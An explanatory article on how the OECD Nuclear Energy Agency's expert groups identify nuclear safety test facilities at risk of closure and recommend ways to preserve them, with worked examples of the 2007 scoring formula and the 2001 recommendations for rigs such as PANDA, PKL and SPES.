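# How the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency identifies and preserves nuclear safety test facilities at risk of closure

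## What are nuclear safety test facilities, and why do they close?

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) through which member countries cooperate on nuclear safety, science and law. It dates from 1958 and had 34 members in 2021. Its Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI) dates from 1973 and consists of senior scientists, engineers and representatives of national regulators. Since 1992 the CSNI has asked a series of expert groups, each called the Senior Expert Group on Safety Research (SESAR), to review the experimental facilities that safety research depends on. The 2001, 2007 and 2021 reports name facilities in danger of closing and recommend ways the CSNI could keep them running.

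Nuclear safety test facilities exist because engineers can rarely test a reactor accident at full size. They would not, for example, break the main coolant pipe of a working power station to see whether the emergency pumps protect the core. Designers and regulators instead use computer codes to calculate how an accident would unfold, and check the codes against experiments at smaller facilities. The NEA's latest expert group gives this account in *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021), hereafter "the 2021 review". It applies especially to thermal-hydraulics, the study of how water, steam and heat move through a reactor.

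### The main kinds of facility

*Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*, the NEA's summary of the 2001 review, defines a facility in a footnote as "a semi-permanent installation, generally larger than bench scale". The term can also cover analytical equipment that a laboratory has built for one type of study. A capability is the ability to perform a given task, which requires both expertise and access to the equipment. A country can therefore own a rig in good repair and still lack the capability if the people who understood the rig have left.

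Cooling-circuit rigs copy the pipes, pumps and steam generators of a reactor at reduced size, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. PKL, in Erlangen, Germany, was one such rig.

Containment facilities reproduce the spaces inside a reactor's containment, the sealed structure around the reactor meant to hold whatever escapes from the cooling circuit. At PANDA, a large multi-compartment facility of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, researchers study how gases flow and spread through such spaces in three dimensions. This matters because an overheating core can produce hydrogen, which may collect in one compartment and burn there even when the average concentration is harmless.

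Researchers use molten-core rigs to study severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged or melts. Large-scale experiments at FARO, a rig at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, provided data on what happens when molten core material meets water. The experiments used the same materials as a real reactor core rather than substitutes.

Test reactors are real reactors built to irradiate fuel and materials rather than to generate electricity. The Halden reactor in Norway was one, and an international research programme around it also studied control rooms and their operators. Other facilities include hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive samples), critical assemblies (small reactors that run at almost no power) and shake tables for earthquake tests.

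### What PKL measured, and why one rig is not enough

PKL takes its name from the German word for the primary coolant circuit. The reactor builder Siemens/KWU put it into service in 1977 with support from the German research ministry. It modelled a 1,300-megawatt pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. In *Integral Test Facility PKL*, Umminger, Dennhardt and colleagues (2012), who ran the facility, give its scale as 1:1 for height and 1:145 for volume, power and flow.

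The rig keeps the reactor's full height despite its smaller volume because differences in height drive the flow when the pumps stop. Hot water rises from the core, and cooler water sinks from the steam generators. A shorter rig would not reproduce this flow correctly. Keeping the height while shrinking the volume 145 times means shrinking the cross-sections 145 times too, and the diameters by the square root of that, about 12. The designers gave up exact volume scaling in a few pipes where steam on its way to the steam generators can hold back water running down to the core. This effect depends on the Froude number, which relates the inertia of a flow to gravity, so they sized those pipes to keep that number in the right range.

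The result was a tall, thin reactor. According to the NEA database entry *PKL-III (IET facility)*, its whole primary circuit held 3.3 cubic metres. Its 314 electric rods delivered 2.5 megawatts, a tenth of the scaled full power. That is enough to simulate the hours after shutdown, when real fuel gives off only residual heat. About 1,500 measuring points took readings during a test, up to 25 times a second. About 1,000 measured temperature, and the rest measured pressure, water level, flow, density and the concentration of boron, which operators dissolve in the coolant to limit the nuclear reaction.

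In 1979, for example, the PKL team was studying large pipe breaks when a much smaller loss of coolant at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, led to a partial meltdown. The team interrupted its programme and soon ran small-leak sequences on the rig, including the Three Mile Island sequence. Umminger and colleagues report that the core stayed cool as long as water covered it. The normal circulation of water broke down, but steam rose to the steam generators, condensed there and flowed back. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the team used the rig to study the loss of all electric power. Neither series had been planned, but both were possible at short notice because the rig and its crew were already there. That is probably the best argument for keeping such a facility open between programmes.

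PKL was also limited by its primary circuit, which could hold only 45 bar, compared with about 140 bar in a real plant. This did not matter for some effects, which occur only at low pressure. For other accidents, the team used a code to calculate the early phase and started the experiment at the point where the pressure had fallen to 45 bar. When the phase of interest occurred at high pressure, they ran the experiment below 50 bar and extrapolated the results, using codes or comparisons with rigs that could operate at full pressure. According to Umminger and colleagues, most of what they observed on the rig applies qualitatively to a real plant, but figures for the plant always require a further calculation.

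Safety analysts therefore rely on computer codes. A thermal-hydraulic system code divides the circuit into many small volumes and balances mass, momentum and energy between them. Researchers fit some of its formulas, such as those for the drag of steam on water, to measurements, and a formula that works in a narrow pipe may fail in a wide one. To validate a code, analysts give it the starting conditions of an experiment and compare its prediction with the measured results. Agreement with PKL alone would be weak evidence that a code is accurate at 140 bar or in pipes twelve times as wide. The Japanese rig LSTF and the French rig BETHSY ran at full pressure, and UPTF in Germany had the full-size geometry of a real plant. The PKL team also repeated one small-leak accident as a counterpart to a test at LSTF, so that analysts could see whether one code predicted both.

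The NEA's 2001 expert group concluded that validating a code requires experiments across a matrix of phenomena, conditions and scales, which no single facility can cover. The group added that licensing increasingly relies on "best-estimate" analysis, which aims for the most realistic answer, whereas older methods combined many pessimistic assumptions. Without those assumptions, analysts need experiments to determine how wrong the code may be. According to the NEA's 2021 group, the existing data serve traditional system codes well but fall short for codes that calculate flow in three dimensions and especially for computational fluid dynamics, which resolves the flow in fine detail.

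Governments have also paid for such work to give regulators independent evidence. PKL's owner, now called Framatome, builds reactors, and a regulator with only the builder's data would have to take much on trust. In the NEA's *Collective Statement Concerning Nuclear Safety Research* (2004), the CSNI and its sister committee of regulators argued that a regulator needs research capability independent of those who seek its approval. They wanted regulators to be able to judge whether the industry's research is complete and sound, but did not ask them to repeat it.

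### Why facilities close

Many facilities close because they have done what their sponsors wanted, so a closure is not necessarily a loss. Large research programmes of the 1970s to 1990s helped to confirm that existing reactors were safe. The NEA's experts wrote in 2021 that the need for some of the work then diminished, as did national funding, and that several large facilities and even whole laboratories closed or cut back.

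Budgets also fell for other reasons. The NEA's 2001 group found that several governments had reduced their safety research and were relying more on private companies, whose spending may not have risen to match. Companies had little reason to fund more research. Very few new plants were expected, so reactor designers turned to servicing and upgrading old ones, which brought no income to rigs for testing new designs. Electricity companies in newly deregulated markets were looking for savings.

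Ageing affects test reactors most. Canada's National Research Universal reactor and Norway's Halden reactor both closed in 2018, and the Japan Materials Testing Reactor has also shut down. The NEA's 2021 group observed that ageing or specialised reactors like these need substantial national support to keep running or to be refurbished, which an outside committee cannot provide.

The last cause is that the country hosting a test rig pays for it, while every country with similar reactors benefits. According to Umminger and colleagues, Western pressurised water reactors are similar enough that tests on a model of a German plant can support conclusions about other companies' plants. A finance ministry that considers only the benefits at home will undervalue the rig. It may also decide that it can rely on a similar rig abroad, and if several ministries do the same, all the rigs close. The experts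 behind the NEA's 2001 review warned that countries "cannot rely on the survival of certain key facilities elsewhere." The NEA's answer is joint projects, in which several countries share the costs and results of a research programme.

The closures are documented, but it is hard to say how much each cause contributes. The reviews describe the pressures but give few budget figures, and they were written by people who work in the field whose funding is at stake.

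### Why a closure is hard to undo

When a test facility closes, the first loss is its staff. In the NEA's 2004 statement, the two committees said that a capability needs a stable programme of challenging work and enough staff to learn from one another. A closed rig has neither, so its experimenters retire or find other jobs, and students who would have trained there go elsewhere. Anyone who later reopened the building would have the valves and wiring diagrams but not the judgement that the experimenters had gained from running many tests.

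The equipment is rarely replaced. The foreword to the NEA's *Nuclear safety research in OECD countries. Capabilities and facilities* (1997) records that in November 1995 the CSNI noted a lack of international support for important new facilities while laboratories were decommissioning old ones and disbanding their teams. Rigs also differ even when they serve the same purpose. PKL was the only one in the world with four identical coolant loops around the reactor vessel, according to *Experimental investigation of PWR accident scenarios at the PKL test facility* (Bryk, Dennhardt and Schollenberger, 2019), so its operators could disable one loop and watch the other three. Facilities are occasionally rebuilt. A recent joint project in the United States on molten core material uses a new facility with some of the expertise and components of an older one, which was possible because the knowledge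 had not yet dispersed.

Closing a facility can leave safety questions unanswered. FARO's operator announced the facility's closure while the 2001 group was still at work, and the group judged that important questions about how molten fuel interacts with water would remain open. Researchers could not rule out the threat of a violent interaction, however improbable, or calculate its effects accurately enough.

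Test data remain usable after a rig closes only if someone maintains them. The NEA's experts warned in 2001 that results from past programmes were disappearing as facilities closed, specialists retired, and nobody paid to keep the records in a form that modern software could read. Data from the PKL rig may fare better. Its owner dismantled the rig after a final series of tests in 2024, according to the NEA's page on its last joint project, *Experimental Thermal Hydraulics for Analysis, Research and Innovations in NUclear Safety (ETHARINUS)*. The company has offered fifteen completed PKL experiments for a follow-on project. Other countries can still learn from those tests, but they can no longer use PKL to investigate new questions.

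### How the reviews began

In 1992 the CSNI set up the first SESAR group to survey ongoing research and identify future needs. The group published its first report in 1994. A second report, in 1996, covered areas of agreement and the growing need for collaboration. Governments largely agreed on what research they needed, but the CSNI began to doubt whether they could sustain it, even together. Also in 1996, it publicly warned against cutbacks.

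In November 1995 the CSNI decided to set up a new group to look at capabilities and facilities. The group's report, which reached the CSNI in December 1997, was a very large catalogue of those in member countries. It also gave a new kind of advice. It said the CSNI should take the lead in organising cooperative projects, act as a forum where countries could identify facilities under threat, and monitor the situation with help from a small group of experts. The CSNI should also look for a way around commercial secrecy and intellectual property rights, which repeatedly hindered cooperation.

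The CSNI accepted the argument in 1997 and continued the SESAR work with a much changed mandate. The new group was to identify facilities of interest for international cooperation, whether or not the host country had proposed them, and recommend specific action. According to the NEA's summary of the group's work, the reason was that "snapshots" were inadequate when the situation kept changing. It changed again before the group finished, with the loss of FARO and BETHSY. The group had to remove BETHSY from its draft list of threatened facilities because the rig was no longer available.

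The CSNI kept the group small for efficiency, limiting it to the countries with the widest and most advanced research programmes. Its fifteen members came from ten of those countries. A staff member of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission chaired it, and Russia and the European Commission sent observers. Most members worked for national laboratories, safety institutes or regulators, some of which had their own facilities to defend. For example, two members came from the Paul Scherrer Institute, whose PANDA facility was first among the thermal-hydraulic rigs the group wanted to save. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because the people who know the rigs best tend to work with them. The group sent its final draft to industry, laboratories and government agencies for comment, but its lists still deserve to be read partly as advocacy. The 2021 group was somewhat broader, with eighteen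 members from fourteen countries.

The NEA's 2021 review presents its conclusions as the group members' personal views, which their employers may not share, and the 1997 report carried a similar caution about national authorities. The group has no money and cannot open or close facilities. The NEA's *Senior Expert Group on Safety Research / Support Facilities* gives it a mandate to recommend actions to the CSNI and the member countries, in a report concise enough for senior managers to use. The CSNI will not host a facility itself, and it acts only if the host country is willing to contribute substantially to the costs.

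In 2001 the CSNI endorsed the experts' findings in the NEA's *Collective Statement on Major Nuclear Safety Research Facilities and Programmes at Risk*. The committee warned that shrinking budgets could close large facilities prematurely and break up experienced teams. Some governments might then struggle, or even be unable, to keep enough expertise to form their own position on safety matters, and so to meet their obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The experts who held most of the knowledge were due to retire within a few years.

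As a remedy, the committee endorsed international "centres of excellence", usually a recognised team at a major facility that several countries agree to support together for a reasonable period. It wanted countries to pool resources, but said nobody should encourage or require them to give up a facility of their own and rely on a centre for information, which limits the savings. Some members wanted centres in every major region of the OECD, and the committee called diversity an asset because a second laboratory can confirm the results of the first. The statement does not resolve the conflict between pooling, which saves most when few rigs remain, and independent confirmation, which needs more than one.

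It ends by encouraging, but not requiring, member countries to support key data, facilities and programmes through international cooperation and funding. No country committed a specific sum, but the first joint projects responding to the experts' recommendations were already taking shape.

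## How do the reviews decide which facilities are essential?

All three expert groups started from unanswered safety questions and asked which ones needed an experiment, which rigs could run it, and whether any of those rigs was about to close. Their methods differed in formality. The 2001 group worked through a table of questions, the 2007 group converted its answers into scores, and the 2021 group applied a short verbal test without ranking the issues again.

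The reviews rely on expert judgement, without a precise definition of "essential". The NEA's 2001 group reported that it had considered what the word meant, then judged facilities from its experience of what information is needed to resolve a safety issue. In practice, the experts considered a facility essential if they believed an important question would go unanswered without it.

### The 2001 template

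Senior experts each took charge of a technical area, such as thermal-hydraulics, fuel or severe accidents, and wrote the chapter on it. They used a template table with a row for every issue, which the group applied to about 97 technical areas and issues.

Each row begins with an open issue, meaning a phenomenon that was unresolved or still highly uncertain. The experts took these issues from earlier SESAR reports, operating experience, industry initiatives and other sources. They then rated each issue's safety significance as High, Medium or Low. They could base the rating on deterministic analysis, which follows one assumed accident to its consequences, or on probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. They could also use qualitative judgement.

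The next column gives the experts' yes-or-no judgement on whether researchers already know enough to resolve the issue. If the answer was no, the experts decided whether resolving it would take a facility or a research programme. The ageing of plant materials shows why they treated this as a separate question. Plenty of data existed, but different organisations held it in different formats, and member countries already had most of the testing equipment needed. The group wanted a shared data bank and saw no need for a jointly run facility.

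The last column records whether the CSNI needs to act. For the severe-accident issue of how a core degrades and melts, the group recommended no action. It judged that knowledge was already sufficient for the high-priority issues in reactors that use ordinary water as coolant, and the QUENCH rig in Germany and the PHEBUS reactor in France would also go on producing data for checking codes. For another severe-accident issue, the contact of molten fuel with water, the group wanted the CSNI to act because the closure of FARO had left important questions open.

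For each area, the group also drew up "minimum programme needs", a baseline for judging how much research member countries had to maintain. The baseline helps the CSNI see which threatened facilities it would still need, but does not by itself identify which facilities are threatened.

### When the CSNI should act

To justify CSNI action, a case had to meet two overriding criteria. It had to involve a major safety issue in the short term (less than five years) that also mattered for future needs, and the facility had to be under threat at the time. A facility with secure funding therefore did not qualify, however important its work, and neither did a threatened facility whose research questions had already been answered.

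The NEA's 2001 group also screened candidates against seven more detailed criteria. One was risk importance, which the experts could take from a probabilistic assessment or judge themselves. Another, called "closure", required the international community to agree that the technical issue was still open. A facility also had to be flexible enough for different users and, where the subject required it, suitable for scaling results up to a real reactor.

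The criterion of uniqueness to the nuclear industry directed resources to work that no other industry was likely to support. Core-melt experiments, thermal-hydraulic rigs, test reactors and hot cells met this criterion, while instrumentation, general heat-transfer research, basic computational fluid dynamics and some work on human factors did not.

The other three criteria concern whether a project could work in practice. The facility needed a clearly identified owner, ideally one committed to supporting an international programme, and management that met modern standards of financial, quality and technical control. For an important facility, the group would raise the possibility of international action even if the host country did not support it at first. Finally, to limit the number of projects, the group set an initial cut-off of US$1 million.

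The template makes the group's reasoning easier to follow, but its yes-or-no answers are coarse. For example, they cannot be used to explain why the group ranked PANDA ahead of PKL among the threatened thermal-hydraulic rigs.

### The 2007 scores

The NEA's 2007 group asked similar questions and assigned numbers to the answers, but only in five areas that it considered unique to the nuclear industry: thermal-hydraulics, fuel, reactor physics (the behaviour of neutrons in the core), severe accidents, and the integrity of equipment and structures. For human factors, plant control, earthquakes and fire, it provided information but made no recommendations. A facility qualified for the study if it cost more than $1 million a year to run or more than $2 million to replace.

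The experts gave three ratings for each pairing of an issue with a facility, and each rating had a point value.

| What the experts rated | Points for High | Points for Medium | Points for Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety relevance of the issue | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| State of knowledge on the issue | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Importance of the facility | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The reviews rate an issue's safety relevance as High if the issue directly concerns a critical safety function, such as shutting down the reactor or removing heat after shutdown. They also rate it High if research on the issue would test a key assumption of the safety analysis or show how serious a possible new problem is. The rating is Medium if research would reduce uncertainty about a known issue, and Low if the issue has no connection with critical safety functions.

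For the state of knowledge, High means existing research programmes will provide everything needed to resolve the issue. Medium means more information would be useful, but engineers can resolve the issue without it by making pessimistic assumptions. Low means nobody can resolve the issue without more information. Low earns the most points here, whereas High earns the most in the other two ratings, because experiments are more needed where less is known.

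A facility's importance is High if the facility can contribute directly to resolving the issue, Medium if it can help reduce uncertainties, and Low if researchers can get the information in other ways.

For each issue, the group multiplied the three values. It then added up the products for all the issues that a facility could address within one technical area:

**score = sum over issues of (safety relevance × state of knowledge × importance of the facility)**

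One issue can therefore add between 0.027 and 1.0 to a facility's score. It adds 1.0 only if it bears directly on safety, it is poorly understood, and the facility can help resolve it. The group warned against comparing scores between technical areas. Fuel and thermal-hydraulics, for example, have different lists of issues, and a facility scored on the longer list has more chances to earn points.

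### PANDA against PUMA

The 2007 group had to compare two threatened test rigs for boiling water reactors, in which the coolant turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. PANDA, in Switzerland, has full height and very large connected vessels, while PUMA, in the United States, was a quarter-scale model. According to the NEA's 2007 review, they were the only large rigs that could reproduce the behaviour of a whole boiling water reactor system. Both were likely to close within one or two years, and the group wanted to save at least one.

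The table below applies the formula to the review's ratings. The experts rated the state of knowledge as Medium (0.6) for all six issues, so this factor does not distinguish between the two rigs.

| Issue | Safety relevance | PANDA: importance and points | PUMA: importance and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety systems, which work without pumps | High | High, 0.60 | Medium, 0.36 |
| Stability and power oscillations | High | Not listed | Medium, 0.36 |
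| Natural circulation of water and steam | High | Medium, 0.36 | Medium, 0.36 |
| Layers of water at different temperatures | Low | High, 0.18 | Medium, 0.11 |
| Repeated heating and cooling of pipework | Low | Medium, 0.11 | Not listed |
| Accidents that begin during shutdown | High | High, 0.60 | Medium, 0.36 |
| **Total** | | **1.85** | **1.55** |

For example, PANDA scores 1.0 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 for passive safety systems. The review gives the totals as 1.9 and 1.6. The same calculation reproduces all thirteen of its thermal-hydraulic scores to within a tenth of a point.

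PANDA leads PUMA by 0.30. If the experts had rated PANDA Medium instead of High for passive safety systems, its score would have fallen by 0.24, leaving it narrowly ahead by 1.61 to 1.55. A Low rating would have lowered its score by 0.42 and put PUMA ahead by 1.55 to 1.43. No single one-step change reverses the order, but two can, for instance if PANDA drops to Medium for both passive safety systems and shutdown accidents. The margin is thin because specialists could easily disagree about whether a facility "contributes directly" to an answer or only "helps reduce uncertainties".

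The choice of point values matters less in this case. With 3, 2 and 1 points in place of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, PANDA would still score higher, by 58 to 52.

The group preferred PANDA, citing its scale, its replacement cost and its versatility, since it was also useful for research on severe accidents. Replacing PANDA would have cost more than $10 million, compared with $2 million to $10 million for PUMA. The thermal-hydraulic score cannot reflect a rig's usefulness for severe-accident research, and its formula does not include cost.

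The ranking does not reflect danger of closure. Canada's RD-14M, which models a reactor cooled by heavy water, ranked first among the thirteen thermal-hydraulic facilities with a score of 3.1, followed by PKL and Japan's LSTF with 2.9 each. The group considered none of the top six to be in imminent danger, so PANDA, which ranked seventh, received the most urgent attention.

### What the formula misses

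The formula does not account for how many other rigs can do the same job. Nearly two-thirds of PANDA's score comes from passive safety systems and shutdown accidents, and the 2007 group listed nine facilities for each. PUMA was one of only two facilities listed for power oscillations, but it earned no extra points for that. The Low rating, which applies when researchers can get the information elsewhere, could have corrected for duplication, but the experts gave it only once in their 66 thermal-hydraulic ratings of facilities.

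Adding up scores across issues also favours versatile rigs over specialised ones. THYNC, a Japanese rig that combined the flow of coolant with a simulated nuclear reaction, could address only power oscillations and scored 0.4. A rig's total depends too on how the experts divided the subject into fourteen issues. If they had split shutdown accidents into two issues, every rig that could study both would have gained points with no change in its capabilities.

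An issue also keeps some weight in the scoring after it has stopped needing research. The group rated knowledge of steam generator tube ruptures as High, which it defines as meaning that existing programmes are enough. A rig that can study them still receives 0.3, half of what PANDA received for passive safety systems.

The experts found no large-scale facility to score for four important issues. One was that debris can clog the strainers through which emergency pumps draw spilled water from the bottom of the containment after a pipe break. The experts rated this issue High for safety relevance and Medium for knowledge. They asked the CSNI's working groups to consider whether new facilities were necessary for any of the four.

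The group treated the score as only one factor. It also considered a facility's versatility, the quality of its instruments, how unique it was, and how expensive it would be to replace. The NEA's 2007 review gives a score of 0.7 to NSRR, a Japanese reactor that subjects fuel to sudden bursts of power. This is apparently a mistake, because the reactor's ratings multiply out to 1.36. NSRR still appeared on the group's list of critical facilities to monitor, which suggests that the score could have little effect on which facilities were listed.

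The scores are most useful as a record of the group's assumptions. An outsider who disagrees with a rating can change it and see whether the conclusion changes, which would be impossible with a recommendation alone.

### What the 2021 review kept and dropped

The NEA's 2021 group said it generally followed the earlier approach. It reviewed the issues from 2007, identified the research each still required, and listed the facilities that could do it. But it did not rank the issues by safety significance again, because it considered them very similar to those of the early 2010s. Unless otherwise noted, it assumed that every issue had medium to high safety relevance and needed more research.

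This saved work but removed information that the 2007 formula depends on. In 2007, three of the fourteen thermal-hydraulic issues had Low safety relevance, and for three others the experts thought existing programmes were sufficient. Readers of the 2021 review cannot tell such cases from the urgent ones. Assuming that every issue needs more research also tends to favour keeping facilities open.

For urgent cases, the group looked for facilities that were unique, versatile and in danger of closing between 2021 and 2024. It also weighed operating cost and whether a replacement would cost more than €5 million. For the longer term, it kept practical criteria from the earlier reviews, including whether anyone could define a useful experimental programme, whether industry would take part, and whether the host country was committed. The group wanted to prioritise support for the most important facilities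 rather than fund whoever applied first.

The 2007 group made no recommendations about fire laboratories because they are not unique to the nuclear industry. The 2021 group made an exception for GALAXIE, a French platform with small, medium and large fire experiments on one site. Researchers there can study fires in cable trays, ventilation systems and glove boxes (sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material) under nuclear plant conditions. The group also cited GALAXIE's experience from three phases of NEA joint projects. Experience is a sensible reason to value a team, but counting it gives an advantage to facilities that have already had NEA support.

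### Two surveys that did not rank facilities

Other bodies have counted nuclear facilities without scoring them. *Identification of European experimental facilities for severe accident research within EU SEAKNOT-project* (Sanchez-Espinoza, Piluso and Herranz, 2025) maps the European rigs used to study severe accidents. SEAKNOT, an EU-funded project that began in 2022, aims to preserve knowledge about such accidents.

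The SEAKNOT team sent a questionnaire to 53 contacts and received 35 answers, which covered 59 facilities. All 29 contacts at the project's partners replied, but only 6 of the 24 outside the project did, and they added just two facilities. Sanchez-Espinoza and colleagues consider the map relatively complete because the main facilities belong to the partners. That is plausible, but with so few replies from outside the project, it is hard to know which facilities elsewhere are missing.

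The questionnaire covered each rig's size, materials, research topics, and current and future programmes. The most worrying result was that 22 of the 59 facilities had no concrete research plan for 2024–2030. The lack of a plan is a useful early warning but a weak measure of the risk of closure. For example, PANDA had no programme listed for 2025–2030, but it had already survived for two decades on a series of projects that each lasted a few years.

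SEAKNOT also assesses experimental needs separately from its count of facilities. Another part of the project ranks the phenomena that matter in a severe accident, and Sanchez-Espinoza and colleagues say that only the finished ranking will show whether Europe's facilities can meet all the experimental needs. The NEA groups considered issues and facilities together, so they could reach recommendations sooner.

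Facility staff classified their own rigs as small, medium or large, and Sanchez-Espinoza and colleagues caution that these labels need technical support before anyone relies on them for new reactor designs. The paper's account of ageing is also doubtful. It puts the average age at around 30 years and dates most of the rigs to the 1980s and 1990s, but its main list gives a starting year before 2000 for only eight of 42 facilities. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy because the owners' legal rights prevent the release of the underlying data.

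The NEA's Nuclear Science Committee, which deals with basic nuclear science and not primarily with safety, produced an earlier and much larger inventory. *Research and Test Facilities Required in Nuclear Science and Technology* (2009) describes this inventory, a database of more than 700 facilities. Twenty experts from ten countries and several international bodies oversaw the work. They compiled the entries from earlier reports, existing databases and their own contacts, asked the operators to confirm the records, and opened the database to the public in 2008. Users could search it by country, type of facility, application or owner.

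A long list of facilities can overstate how many are suitable. For measurements of nuclear data, such as how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, the experts warned that far fewer facilities were suitable than a quick reading suggested, because many could not reach the accuracy that modern users required or handle radioactive samples. The CSNI's groups reduce this problem by asking what a rig can contribute to a particular issue, but that takes much more expert time per facility.

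The 2009 experts also wanted to keep existing facilities in operation, as far as appropriate, because abandoned technologies sometimes come back, as the high-temperature reactor did. The CSNI's tests tend to leave out this reason, since a facility for a dormant technology is unlikely to pass a test that requires a major short-term safety issue. But one could make the same argument for almost any old facility, so it gives little help in choosing between them.

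The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's experts urged the committee to keep updating the database because it would help in regular reviews of fields with a high risk of losses. Reviewers can get names and contacts from a public inventory like this, but they still have to judge which losses would matter.

### Who makes the judgements

The reviews rely on expert judgement at almost every step to decide which issues to list, how much each one matters, whether knowledge is sufficient and how much a rig can contribute. The formula combines these judgements consistently but does not make them more accurate.

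The NEA's 2001 group tried to limit individual bias by agreeing on all its recommendations as a group and arranging a peer review. It reported that consensus was possible in every area, so it published no minority opinions. Unanimity gives the CSNI a clear message, but readers can't tell which decisions were close. The 2007 group took advice from the CSNI's working groups and invited the International Atomic Energy Agency and the NEA's committee of regulators to comment on its draft.

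Neither group mentions, in describing its method, a rule that members must stand aside when their own institution's rigs are discussed. The 2001 group had two members each from the Paul Scherrer Institute, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. Under the scoring system adopted in 2007, even mild favouritism could affect the ranking. PKL and LSTF had identical totals of 2.86 before rounding, so changing a single rating by one step would have put either ahead.

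The record does not show that anyone inflated a rating, and at least one decision suggests otherwise. The 2001 group found that more research was needed on how the cores of Canadian-type reactors break up in an accident, but it recommended no CSNI action because AECL had already established new programmes and facilities for this work. Experts from the host laboratory know the rig, so a better safeguard than excluding them would be to let them supply the facts and have others assign the ratings.

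### What the cost thresholds leave out

The thresholds exist because international projects take a lot of organising. The 2007 group wanted to consider only facilities that would need a cooperative effort to finance. This assumes that one country can keep a cheaper rig running by itself, but a country that can pay may choose not to. The NEA's 2021 group evidently saw this problem, because it called for continued attention to smaller unique facilities at risk, even though its review emphasised expensive ones.

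A whole class of equipment can also be left out because there is too much of it to track. The 2007 group called hot cells and autoclaves (pressure vessels for testing materials) essential to safety research, but there were too many for the CSNI to follow. It left each country to monitor its own and report any serious losses. Because each hot cell may seem dispensable on its own, a gradual decline across several countries could go unnoticed.

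PHEBUS was unique and represented a large investment, but the 2007 group thought the CSNI could not organise a project there because operating costs were too high and experiments took too long to prepare. The group left the French authorities to take the lead. The method therefore works best for facilities that are too expensive for one country but affordable for several countries together.

The 2021 group also generally left out company-owned hot cells and test loops used mainly for reactor builders or operators, unless they were uniquely suited to resolving a current safety concern. PKL, which belonged to a reactor builder, shows why that exception is necessary.

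Replacement cost is also a poor measure of the expertise of the people who run a rig. The NEA's definition of a capability includes expertise, but neither the 2001 template nor the 2007 tables have a column for staff. The SEAKNOT questionnaire did cover staff, with questions to each operator about how many permanent staff, temporary staff and doctoral students worked on the rig, and whether anyone with critical experimental skills would retire within five years without a replacement.

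## What did the reviews of 2001, 2007 and 2021 recommend?

The three expert groups recommended different actions depending on how soon a facility might close. If closure was likely within a few years, they usually recommended that the CSNI support a joint project there. If a facility was important but in no immediate danger, they asked the CSNI to monitor it. The 2001 group also tried to protect expertise in fields that did not depend on any single facility, and the 2021 group covered hazards and reactor types that the earlier groups had left out.

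### The thermal-hydraulic rigs of 2001

The NEA's 2001 group expected three large thermal-hydraulic facilities to close within two years. It ranked them in order of priority as PANDA, PKL and SPES. The group recommended a common experimental programme using all three. Countries with other major rigs could contribute specific tests and receive results from abroad in return. The group hoped that a place in an international programme would help each facility get funding at home or from the European Commission.

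The group valued PANDA as a flexible, large-scale facility for studying three-dimensional flow, containments with several compartments, and passive heat removal. Designers of newer reactors were starting to rely on passive systems, which researchers knew less about than conventional emergency cooling. Passive systems depend on weak natural forces such as gravity, so a small leak, a badly angled pipe or a little trapped gas can change how well they work.

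Researchers used PKL mainly for experiments on boron dilution, accidents during shutdown, and ways for operators to stop an accident before it damages the core. Boron dilution can occur when steam condenses in the steam generators into water that contains no boron. If enough of this water reaches the core at once, the nuclear reaction could restart. Shutdown has its own dangers because workers may have opened the cooling circuit, and a low water level can let air into the pumps that remove the remaining heat.

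SPES had three coolant loops and ran at full pressure. The group wanted it for studying how new reactor designs behave and for improving emergency procedures. It could also reproduce conditions that PKL could not. The NEA's 2021 group named SPES among the rigs suited to experiments on accidents in which the control rods fail to stop the reaction. Those experiments need full power as well as full height and pressure.

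Four other rigs were in no immediate danger, but the NEA's 2001 group asked the CSNI to make sure that they, or suitable successors, remained available. APEX and PUMA in the United States had contributed much of the evidence for certifying advanced reactor designs. Canada's RD-14M supported the country's heavy-water reactors, and Japan's LSTF could test accidents at full pressure.

The group was less clear about how many rigs the world needed. It wanted to keep experimental capability almost at its existing level, with expertise in several places, because each rig had at least one important feature that no other could replace. Yet it also proposed, as a longer-term action, a study of whether one major facility for each reactor type would be enough worldwide. The group may have wanted only to prepare for smaller budgets, but a finance ministry looking for savings could easily have cited the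 second recommendation to argue against the first.

### Molten cores and fission products

In the severe-accident field, the 2001 group wanted the CSNI to consider joint projects on MACE and RASPLAV. Experimenters used MACE to study whether water can cool molten core material that has escaped from the reactor vessel. The group would back a MACE project only if the host country proposed one.

RASPLAV concerned an earlier stage of the accident, when the melt is still in the bottom of the vessel. Researchers needed to know how the melt separates into layers and how well water inside or outside the vessel cools it, to help them judge whether operators can keep it from breaking through. Proposals for continuing RASPLAV also included research on core catchers, structures below the vessel that would hold and cool the melt if it broke through.

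After FARO, few rigs remained for experiments on molten fuel and water, mainly ALPHA in Japan, which also faced possible closure, and MAGICO. The group said events had already overtaken it, and its response was cautious. It recommended a meeting of specialists to decide which experiments were still necessary, which facilities could do them, and whether an international centre would help. The CSNI approved the meeting. The group also wanted a data bank for existing measurements, but it did not choose a rig to save.

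The group recommended a centre of excellence, instead of a project at one rig, for research on iodine and other fission products, the radioactive atoms that nuclear fission leaves behind. Iodine matters because it escapes easily from damaged fuel and collects in the human thyroid. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had already lost some of their research capability in this field, including Canada's Blowdown Test Facility and Radioiodine Test Facility.

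The NEA's experts thought expertise was perhaps even more important than the facilities. Predicting how much radioactive material would escape takes knowledge of reactor physics, materials, chemistry and aerosols, and specialists need years of practical experience. The proposed centre would link existing research programmes so specialists in countries with shrinking programmes could keep working with colleagues elsewhere. The specialists would also test their computer codes on common problems. The CSNI was to begin by asking which countries wanted to host the centre.

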